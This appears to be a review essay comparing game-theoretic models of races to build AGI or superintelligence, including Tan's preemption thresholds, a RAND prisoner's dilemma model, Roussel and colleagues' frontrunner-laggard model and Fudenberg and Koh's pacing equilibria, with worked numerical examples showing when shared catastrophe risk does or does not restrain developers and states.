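| Probability of alignment | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 520 | 1,020 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 15.2 | 20.2 |

Safety research shrinks the suicide region from a width of 500 to about 5. But it also lowers the preemption threshold, because a safer AGI is more likely to deliver the prize. At the learning rate of 0.2 per year, raising the probability of a safe AGI from 0.8 to 0.99 would take another 15 years, and a player above the preemption threshold has no reason to wait that long if its rival won't.

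The planner's threshold is probably too low. Tan's planner counts only the two players' losses from a catastrophe, although everyone else would suffer too. The planner also deploys as soon as the joint payoff rises above zero. As Weeds showed for a firm with no rival, a decision-maker who can wait should require a higher payoff than this when the value is uncertain. Tan's model gives the planner a further reason to wait, because π improves with time.

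### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

In a nuclear standoff, the fear of a shared disaster does restrain both sides. To show why, Tan writes a similar payoff for a first strike. Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, V is the value of victory and D is the cost of retaliation. A state that holds back keeps the status quo, which is worth about zero. It therefore strikes only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, and the threshold is

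V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This threshold rises as D increases or as the enemy's arsenal becomes harder to destroy. With I = 10 and D = 500, the threshold is 137.5 if a first strike has an 80% chance of success and 4,600 if it has a 10% chance.

The formula is the same as the one for the break-even threshold when S = 0. Tan changes only the payoff from waiting, which is zero in the nuclear case and −(1 − π)D in the AGI case. If a developer that held back could also expect zero, the size of the catastrophe would restrain it just as it restrains a nuclear power. The comparison clearly shows what the cancellation depends on, but it isn't a separate argument for the cancellation.

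Tan also argues that no threat of retaliation can deter the first deployment of AGI, because an aligned system would let the leader dominate its rival completely and a misaligned one would harm both sides. Rivals may be able to act earlier, however. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers would forcibly stop a rival from building a system that surpasses people in every strategically important field. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises the methods they have in mind as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

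A credible threat of this kind would harm only the player trying to lead, so it wouldn't cancel out. In the example, following would be the better choice if the expected loss from the threat exceeded 70. Tan's argument rules out retaliation after a successful deployment, but not sabotage beforehand.

### Developers who think they are safer

So far both players have had the same π. Many developers believe that they are more careful than their rivals, and Tan shows that this belief makes the race worse. Let π_self be the probability that a player's own AGI is aligned and π_rival the probability that its rival's is. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following is

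π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the harm that a player expects to prevent by deploying before a less careful rival. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6. Leading still has an expected value of −30, but following now has an expected value of −0.4 × 500 = −200. The advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170, and the premium accounts for the extra 100.

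The preemption threshold becomes (I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self, which is −112.5 here. A negative threshold means the player would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival deploy first. At V = 0, it would lose 110 by leading and 200 by following.

The size of the catastrophe now matters, but a larger one gives the player more reason to hurry. Those who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the most reason to rush, if they also distrust their rivals. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). When several well-meaning parties can each take a risky step alone, the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to take it, even if the others are right to hold back.

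If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, but the true figure is 0.6 for both. Each expects a payoff of −30 from leading, but the true expected payoff is 60 − 200 − 10 = −150. Each also believes that leading is better than following by 170, when the real advantage is 50.

The same formula can favour restraint. A player that gives itself a 0.6 chance of deploying safely and its rival a 0.8 chance expects −150 from leading and −100 from following, so it lets the rival go first. The greater the danger, the stronger this preference. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are in this position when they consider overtaking a rival. The cost of a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only when the danger is the same whoever deploys.

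Tan's real-world examples involve developers who trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. He cites Dario Amodei's case for Anthropic working at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's presentation of his company xAI as a corrective to its competitors, and Sam Altman's argument that AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan interprets all three as claims to superior safety. But Altman's argument, as Tan reports it, is at least partly about who would hold power. That motive concerns what a rival would do with an aligned AGI, so it would make following worse even if the rival's system were perfectly safe.

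### Warning shots

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not by itself decisively change the race, although some people expect such a warning shot, a kind of Chernobyl for AGI, to frighten developers into cooperating. In his examples, a trading system could set off a financial crash while pursuing higher returns, a program that balances the electricity grid could cut off hospitals, or criminals could use a freely available model to make a new pathogen.

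Suppose a disaster convinces both players that D is 1,000 rather than 500. At V = 100, the payoff would be −130 for leading and −200 for following. The break-even threshold for V would rise from 137.5 to 262.5, but leading would still be better by 70. If a player also thought it was safer than its rival, by 0.8 to 0.6, the saviour premium would double to 200 and the disaster would speed up the race.

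Tan considers another paradox of this kind, described by Growiec and Prettner (2025). They argue that when people recognise a greater threat of extinction, they value the uncertain future less, become more impatient, and so have less incentive to reduce the threat.

Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, but his own examples would also be news about π. A crash caused by a trading system shows that such systems fail more often than people thought. Suppose both players lower their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5. The preemption threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and at V = 100 the advantage of leading falls from 70 to 40. The race continues because V is still far above the threshold, but it would stop if V were 15. A warning shot could therefore slow a race that was barely worthwhile to the players, and it could stop even a valuable one if they concluded that an aligned AGI was very unlikely.

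Tan accepts that a severe enough disaster might also lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by holding developers liable or making them share the prize.

### What Tan leaves unsolved

Tan derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. He assumes that V moves randomly around a steady trend, as share prices do in standard models of finance, but neither the trend nor the volatility appears in the thresholds. The thresholds therefore stay the same whatever path V takes, which he regards as a strength. But this approach doesn't determine when the players would deploy or what the option to wait is worth, and he leaves both questions to future research.

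If π were already 0.8 and both players could deploy, one of them would do so when V reached 12.5, and the race would end before V reached 100. In the example, something must therefore have prevented both from deploying sooner, most likely the lack of a working system, but the payoffs don't include any such obstacle.

The gap also matters for the cancellation, which relies on comparing a player's deployment now with its rival's deployment now. If the rival would otherwise deploy a year later, its system would benefit from another year of safety research. The two chances of catastrophe would then differ, and D would no longer cancel. Tan's algebra therefore applies to the last moment before a rival deploys, while Fudenberg and Koh's model covers a whole race.

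Tan also takes the speed of safety learning as given and equal for both players. In an extension, he lets each player choose how much to invest in safety research, with diminishing returns. If the players invest different amounts, their systems are not equally safe, and the saviour premium arises even if neither misjudges the other. Tan says a companion paper develops this fully, but it does not yet seem to be public.

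His formulas suggest that although D has no effect on whether an equally safe player wants to go first, it gives that player a strong reason to pay for any safety measure that doesn't slow it down. If the leader in the example can raise π from 0.8 to 0.9 without delay, its payoff goes from −30 to 90 − 50 − 10 = 30. The gain is 0.1 × (V + D) = 60, most of which comes from the smaller risk of catastrophe.

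## Why shared danger can make restraint rational

Tan's players compare only leading and following, because each expects the other to deploy. A player whose rival might hold back must also consider the outcome in which neither rushes and the danger is smaller. If the rival does hold back, a player that rushes adds danger that would not otherwise exist. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason the player has to hold back too.

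### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI.

The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. The example in the table uses invented values: A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

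| What happens | A country's payoff | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 30 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 10 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | −10 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

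When c is 50, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and only 30 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 10 by accelerating and −10 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It is also known as a trust game, because each country prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

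To find the point where one game turns into the other, subtract the payoff when both hold back from the payoff for accelerating alone. The difference is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part is what a country gains from its better chance of being first, which is 0.25 × 80 = 20 in the example. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and in a trust game if c is above 20.

If a country's rival accelerates, the same subtraction gives (0.5 − x)(A − B). The c cancels, as it does in Tan, because both countries bear it whether or not this one accelerates too. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium here however large the danger, so Abraham and colleagues agree with Tan about how to respond to a rival that rushes.

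The cancellation assumes that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second accelerating country made a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 50 if one accelerates and by 80 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets −10 by holding back and −20 by accelerating too, so it holds back. Mutual acceleration stops being an equilibrium once the second country's acceleration lowers each payoff by more than a further 20.

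### When the choice repeats

Governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. AGI has the same probability, h, of arriving in each round. Until then, both countries earn returns from less advanced AI.

Suppose first that each country keeps to one pace throughout. Let g be the extra return per round that a country earns by accelerating alone, compared with the return when both hold back. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

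h × [c − (0.5 − x)(A − B)] > (1 − h) × g.

With c = 50 and g = 2, the condition becomes 30h > 2(1 − h), which holds only if h, the chance that AGI arrives in each round, is above about 6%. Below that, the interim profits from accelerating outweigh the danger. With c = 10 and g = −2, restraint is more profitable in the interim, and it is stable if h is below about 17%, even though a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma.

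Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round as one of the conditions that help cooperation. A low chance helps only if developers gain more from holding back than from racing in the period before AGI arrives. If faster development also brings better products to market sooner, a long wait for AGI discourages restraint.

Countries that can react to each other have another way to sustain restraint. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. Leaving interim returns aside, a country that breaks away keeps its advantage of 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, which has probability h, but it bears the cost c no matter when AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable if c is greater than 20h. If h is 0.2 and c is 10, breaking away is worth 60 − 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 54, less than the 60 from continued restraint.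 Repeated choices can thus sustain restraint even when the danger is too small to restrain countries that choose only once.

This works only if each country can tell that the other has accelerated. It also requires an uncertain end date. If the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round will be the last, they have no reason to hold back in that round and, by backward induction, none in any earlier round.

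### When one state is ahead

The countries in the RAND model are identical, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard competing to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state either races or pauses. If the winner paused, its system is completely safe (s = 1), but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states (s = 0.85).

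The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys cover the dangers of advanced AI in general, but in the model the 15% is only the danger that racing adds.

Four more quantities describe the contest:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead in capability |
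| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner-takes-all) |
| C | The cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about the result |

A state gets a payoff of 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses trades 0.15 in safety for 0.15 in capability.

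In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one of the states always builds it. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness parameter that Emery-Xu and colleagues use.

The next example is a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which luck matters little (σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). The numbers from here on are calculated from the published formulas.

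Suppose the states are level and one of them expects the other to pause. If it pauses too, it wins half the time and there is no danger. If it races, it wins 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Racing is worthwhile only if C is less than 19.5/12.3, or 1.59.

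If a state expects its rival to race, pausing gives it an 18% chance of winning and leaves a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing raises its chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7, so racing is then worthwhile as long as C is below 8.86. At C = 2, evenly matched states are therefore in a trust game. Each gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.125 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.45 and its rival gets −0.06.

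In general, pausing is the best response to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and the best response to a race if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

Here B is (1 − s)/σ, which equals 1.5 in the example, and q is the rival's probability of winning when both make the same choice. Since q differs between the frontrunner and the laggard, C has four thresholds.

| Lead Δ | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
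|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

A state pauses when C is above the threshold that applies to it. At C = 2 and a lead of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does. Racing adds 0.15 to its capability, more than enough to close the gap, and gives it a 62% chance of beating a frontrunner that pauses. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard won't, so both race. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Compared with a mutual pause, it lowers the frontrunner's payoff from 0.73 to 0.32 and the laggard's from 0.27 to −0.07. Only the laggard would race against a rival that paused, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

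At a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it is still more likely to win. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. The chance of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% when both states race.

The other two situations are Trust, the trust game between level states, and Safe Harmony, in which a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. At a lead of 0.1, Safe Harmony begins when C exceeds 4.31. The frontrunner then pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to pause because it knows this. Between level states, mutual racing remains an equilibrium until C exceeds 8.86.

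Restraint is easier when luck matters more. If σ doubles to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.1 and C at 2, the only equilibrium changes from mutual racing to a mutual pause. Cutting corners now raises the laggard's chance of winning only from 38% to 56%, instead of from 27% to 62%, which is no longer worth the danger. A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7 and σ stays at 0.1, the two states are in a trust game.

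A riskier race has mixed effects. Suppose racing carried a 50% chance of catastrophe and, as the model requires, a larger boost of 0.5. A state level with its rival would pause if the rival paused, for any positive C. If the rival raced, the state would race too unless C was at least about 73, because the boost would be so large that a state that paused alone would have almost no chance of winning.

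### What counts as a pause

In this model, if both states pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence, and its system is safe. Evenly matched states each have an even chance of winning. Even a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but a state that had halted development could not win against one that hadn't. The payoffs therefore fit slow, careful development better than a moratorium.

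The result would change if a state that paused couldn't win, and if a joint pause meant that nobody built anything and each state got 0. A state that raced alone would then win for certain and get 0.85 − 0.15C, which is positive when C is below 5.67. At C = 2 it would get 0.55, more than it would get from a joint pause, so the trust game between level states would disappear.

Zero is a low value for a moratorium, because it treats the present state of the world as no better than subjection to a dominant rival. If a mutual moratorium were worth 0.5 to each state, neither would break it once C exceeded 2.33. But if one state raced, the other would race too, however high C was and whatever the moratorium was worth, because racing would give it a chance at the prize and leave the danger at 15%. Tan's cancellation therefore applies again, and Safe Harmony no longer occurs.

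So a large enough C can rule out mutual racing only if a careful state can still win and therefore has some chance of replacing a dangerous system with a safe one. If being careful means dropping out of the race, shared danger can make mutual restraint stable, but it can't make mutual racing unstable.

### The trust dilemma over superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue, without a formal model, that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. They accept two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race and try to show that these make racing a mistake. The first, which other researchers doubt, is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand the stakes and care most about their own survival.

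On these assumptions, a state that falls behind has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the system is ready. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state might avoid an attack, and reject each of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but the project would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security can also make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

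In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a race would lead to war. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless activity, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

A second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or act to stop it. A sudden leap would leave the least time to develop ways to control the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence could use it to take over their own country.

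Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to building superintelligence, even unopposed. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer would get more than 10.

A state with these preferences may still race if it distrusts its rival. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds its own and accepts the smaller risk. If it put China's chance of going ahead below 10%, it would hold back. The severity of the disaster doesn't affect the choice, because the two outcomes are equally bad and only their probabilities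 differ.

Katzke and Futerman claim that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both states to prefer mutual restraint. That is true of a state that puts survival above everything else, but not of one that weighs the danger against the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a 15% risk doesn't stop level states from racing if C is 1. Political upheaval is also a weak deterrent, because the leaders who decide whether to race may not share any fear citizens have of concentrated power if they expect to hold that power themselves.

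### Pausing from behind

In most race models, the laggard is the one that cuts corners. *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a laggard with no hope of winning should instead stop, and prove to the frontrunner that it has stopped. Without a competitor, the frontrunner may take more time over safety, which would make the laggard more likely to survive.

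The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard's situation:

- It can't overtake the frontrunner if both keep their present speeds.
- The frontrunner won't slow down enough of its own accord to be overtaken.
- The laggard would rather live under the frontrunner than see an AI take over.
- The first to reach some critical level of capability will control the world, so there is no second prize worth racing for.

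The frontrunner should then pause too if it would notice the laggard resuming, if it could stay ahead by resuming at the same time, and if no new approach to AI could let the laggard catch up in the meantime. Under these conditions, pausing lets the frontrunner make its victory safer without losing the race.

The laggard doesn't need to be confident that the frontrunner will respond by pausing. If stopping has a 30% chance of prompting a pause, and a pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points, then stopping reduces the risk by 3 points on average, and any reduction is a gain for a laggard with no chance of winning.

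That conclusion is fragile, because most laggards have some chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing safely is worth 0 and a takeover is worth −500. A laggard with a 2% chance of winning gives up about 2 by stopping, and a reduction in risk of 3 percentage points is worth 15, so it should stop. If the frontrunner's pause would cut the risk by only 1 point, stopping would be worth 0.3 × 0.01 × 500 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the laggard should continue. In Roussel and colleagues' model, even a laggard far behind races at C = 2, because it always has some chance of winning by luck and can't influence a frontrunner that chooses at the same time.

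The third condition also rules out a laggard whose enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, is greater than 1. Such a laggard has a reason to make the race as dangerous as possible.

The post's author has since mostly abandoned the argument. In a May 2026 note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, he writes that AI progress may not be smooth enough for this sequence of moves and that a short pause would probably not be enough to solve alignment. The second objection makes the benefit of stopping small, which is a serious problem for the argument unless the laggard has no chance of winning.

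### What states believe about the danger and each other

Nobody has measured C, so a state acts on how much harm it believes a catastrophe would do, relative to what it believes it could win. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite the declaration on the dangers of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed.

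This evidence shows growing concern, but most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show how governments weigh the danger against the prize. If a state doubled its estimate of the prize's value but kept its estimate of the damage the same, C would fall from 2 to 1 and the trust game between level states would become a race. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the model's conditions hold today as a separate question.

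Restraint is rational only if both states are concerned enough about the danger. If one of two evenly matched states puts C at 2 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race regardless of what the first does, so the first does better to race too.

Even when both states see the same danger, a trust game can end in either equilibrium. The payoffs determine how confident a state must be in its rival before restraint becomes the better choice, and this threshold varies widely. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. For evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model, the threshold is 79% at C = 2 and 20% at C = 5.

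In the RAND model, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 20/c in the earlier example. This threshold is 40% when c is 50 and 10% when c is 200. The greater the danger, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back, but the threshold never falls to zero.

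## When two firms can keep adjusting their speed

Trust matters less if a firm can try slowing down and speed up again when its rival doesn't follow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can change speed at any moment and immediately see each other's progress. Neither firm ever wins the race, and both earn profits until a disaster happens, if one ever does. Each chooses whether to race at full speed or pace itself by developing only as fast as safety advances.

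### The firms and the safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a halt) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability that is safe at the time. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the hazard.

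A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's profit rises by 22% when its own capability increases by 0.1 and falls by 10% when its rival's does. If both capabilities increase by 0.1, each firm's profit rises by 11%, so both firms gain from advancing together as long as nothing goes wrong.

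### What pacing and racing are worth

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples combines these values with a discount rate r of 3 and a safety speed g of 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary. Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold and each earns profit at a rate of 1. If profit grows at rate n, each firm's profit stream is worth 1/(r − n) today.

When both firms pace, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) = 0.5, so permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. When both race, profit grows twice as fast, at α − β = 1, but they face a hazard from the start. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profit just as a higher discount rate would. At a hazard of 0.9, permanent racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, so both firms would prefer that both pace.

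In general the hazard isn't constant, because racing firms move further and further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the rising danger to a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing from the threshold worth the same as it really is. Calling it H, the two values are:

Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + H)

H is an average of the hazards the firms would face as they race, with more weight on the early ones. In the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9.

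### Three levels of danger

When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's speed rises by 1 − g. This adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of their profits and exposes them to the hazard H. Both do better by pacing if H is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If H is lower than that, pacing can't last, because a firm that races forever gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does. A slower rival would only raise its profits.

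A second cutoff determines when a firm would slow down against a rival that always races. If the two firms are level, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival alone then determines it. A firm can make the race safer by slowing down alone only while it is ahead.

Suppose a frontrunner at the threshold paces while its rival races. In the example, its profit stays constant at 1, because its own progress adds gα = 1 to the growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts β = 1. That constant profit is worth 1/3 ≈ 0.333, less than the 0.345 from racing. Pacing alone becomes worthwhile only when H exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 here.

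| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

These results are for Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the threshold and the two firms' current positions, not on how they got there.

At a hazard of 0.9 the firms are in the middle range, which resembles the trust game of the one-time models. Fudenberg and Koh give the frontrunner a lead of 0.1 at the threshold. If its rival always races, the frontrunner gets 0.345 by racing. It gets 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, and then racing. But if the rival would also pace after catching up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 under their formula. So the frontrunner's decision depends on what it expects its rival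 to do once they are level.

In July 2026, over a thousand employees of AI companies described a similar bind in their statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper cutoff stays at 1. Stronger rivalry makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that race together cancel more of each other's gains. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, more enmity makes teams less safe.

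### Letting the laggard catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy tells each firm what to do from any position. A laggard always races until it has caught up. What level firms do depends on where they are:

- Below the threshold, both race up to it.
- At the threshold, both develop at speed g.
- A little above it, both halt until safety catches up, and then pace.
- Far above it, both race forever.

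The frontrunner chooses when, if ever, to slow down or halt so that its rival can catch up.

The laggard races under a cooperative strategy because it adds no danger while it is behind, and the sooner it catches up, the less the frontrunner loses by waiting. If the laggard also slowed down, the frontrunner would have less reason to wait for it.

The size of the lead matters for the same reason. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, a frontrunner at the threshold waits if its lead is less than about 0.29. With a lead of 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.339, so it races forever. Waiting means giving up the lead, so a long lead can discourage it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a long lead can make the frontrunner safer. But once the effective hazard is above 1, a frontrunner at the threshold will wait no matter how far behind the laggard is.

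Firms that have already passed the threshold may keep racing. At the same constant hazard, two evenly matched firms will halt only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that safety research closes in about 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, the lost growth and the danger during the wait outweigh the benefit of reaching safety, so they race forever. At a hazard of 2, they would halt from up to 0.14 above the threshold.

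Even in the pacing-only range, a frontrunner that starts above the threshold may take more risk before it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh show this for a safety speed of 0.9 and a hazard that rises steadily from zero. The frontrunner first races a little further, then halts until its rival and the threshold catch up. With a constant hazard, it would never gain by postponing the halt.

### Threats and the limits on all equilibria

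Firms can also react to what their rival did earlier. Under the grim trigger, which Abraham and colleagues also use, any departure from pacing starts permanent racing. In the example, a firm that departs gets at most 0.345 from that point, less than the 0.400 it would get by continuing to pace. The threat of permanent racing is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races.

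The grim trigger's harsher threat of permanent racing doesn't extend the range in which pacing is possible. It works only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which gives the same lower cutoff of (1 − g)(α − β). Below that, a firm prefers permanent racing to pacing, so the threat doesn't deter it. After a single mistake or false alarm, firms using the grim trigger also never return to pacing, whereas under the pacing strategy they can return once they are level again.

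Fudenberg and Koh then ask what must be true of every subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever threats and promises the firms use. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold always race forever. The discounting condition is

r + H > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

In the example, the right-hand side is 5, so the theorem doesn't apply when r is 3. At a hazard of 0.4, r would have to be above 4.6.

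When the danger is high, the probability that a disaster has happened by any given date has an upper limit in equilibrium. A firm can always secure the racing value by racing. If it pauses instead and lets its rival go ahead, the rival's caution protects them both, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is great enough, pausing therefore guarantees a firm more than racing does. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee further. An equilibrium with too great a risk of disaster would pay the firms less than this guarantee, so it can't exist.

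The proof requires r to exceed α and g to exceed one half, and its ceiling on risk is loose. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.9 and a constant hazard, the upper cutoff is 0.2, but under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas the guarantee exceeds the racing value only once the hazard exceeds about 14. Until then, the ceiling allows as much risk as permanent racing. Their case that danger rules out racing is thus much stronger for firms that respond only to current positions than for firms that can use any strategy.

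Cooperation isn't always safe either. If the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, and the firms are patient enough that r + H is less than α, they have an equilibrium in which both do better than by pacing. They take turns, one racing while the other waits, and accept the danger. The firms in the example are too impatient for this.

### Faster safety research

Both cutoffs fall as g rises. The next table keeps α at 2 and β at 1 and holds the hazard constant at 0.3.

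| Safety speed g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

When safety advances faster, the firms give up less speed by pacing, which makes pacing more attractive. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms don't get as far above the threshold, and this could tempt them to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, provided that each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the step before. Under that condition, safety research doesn't backfire as it can in Stafford and colleagues' model.

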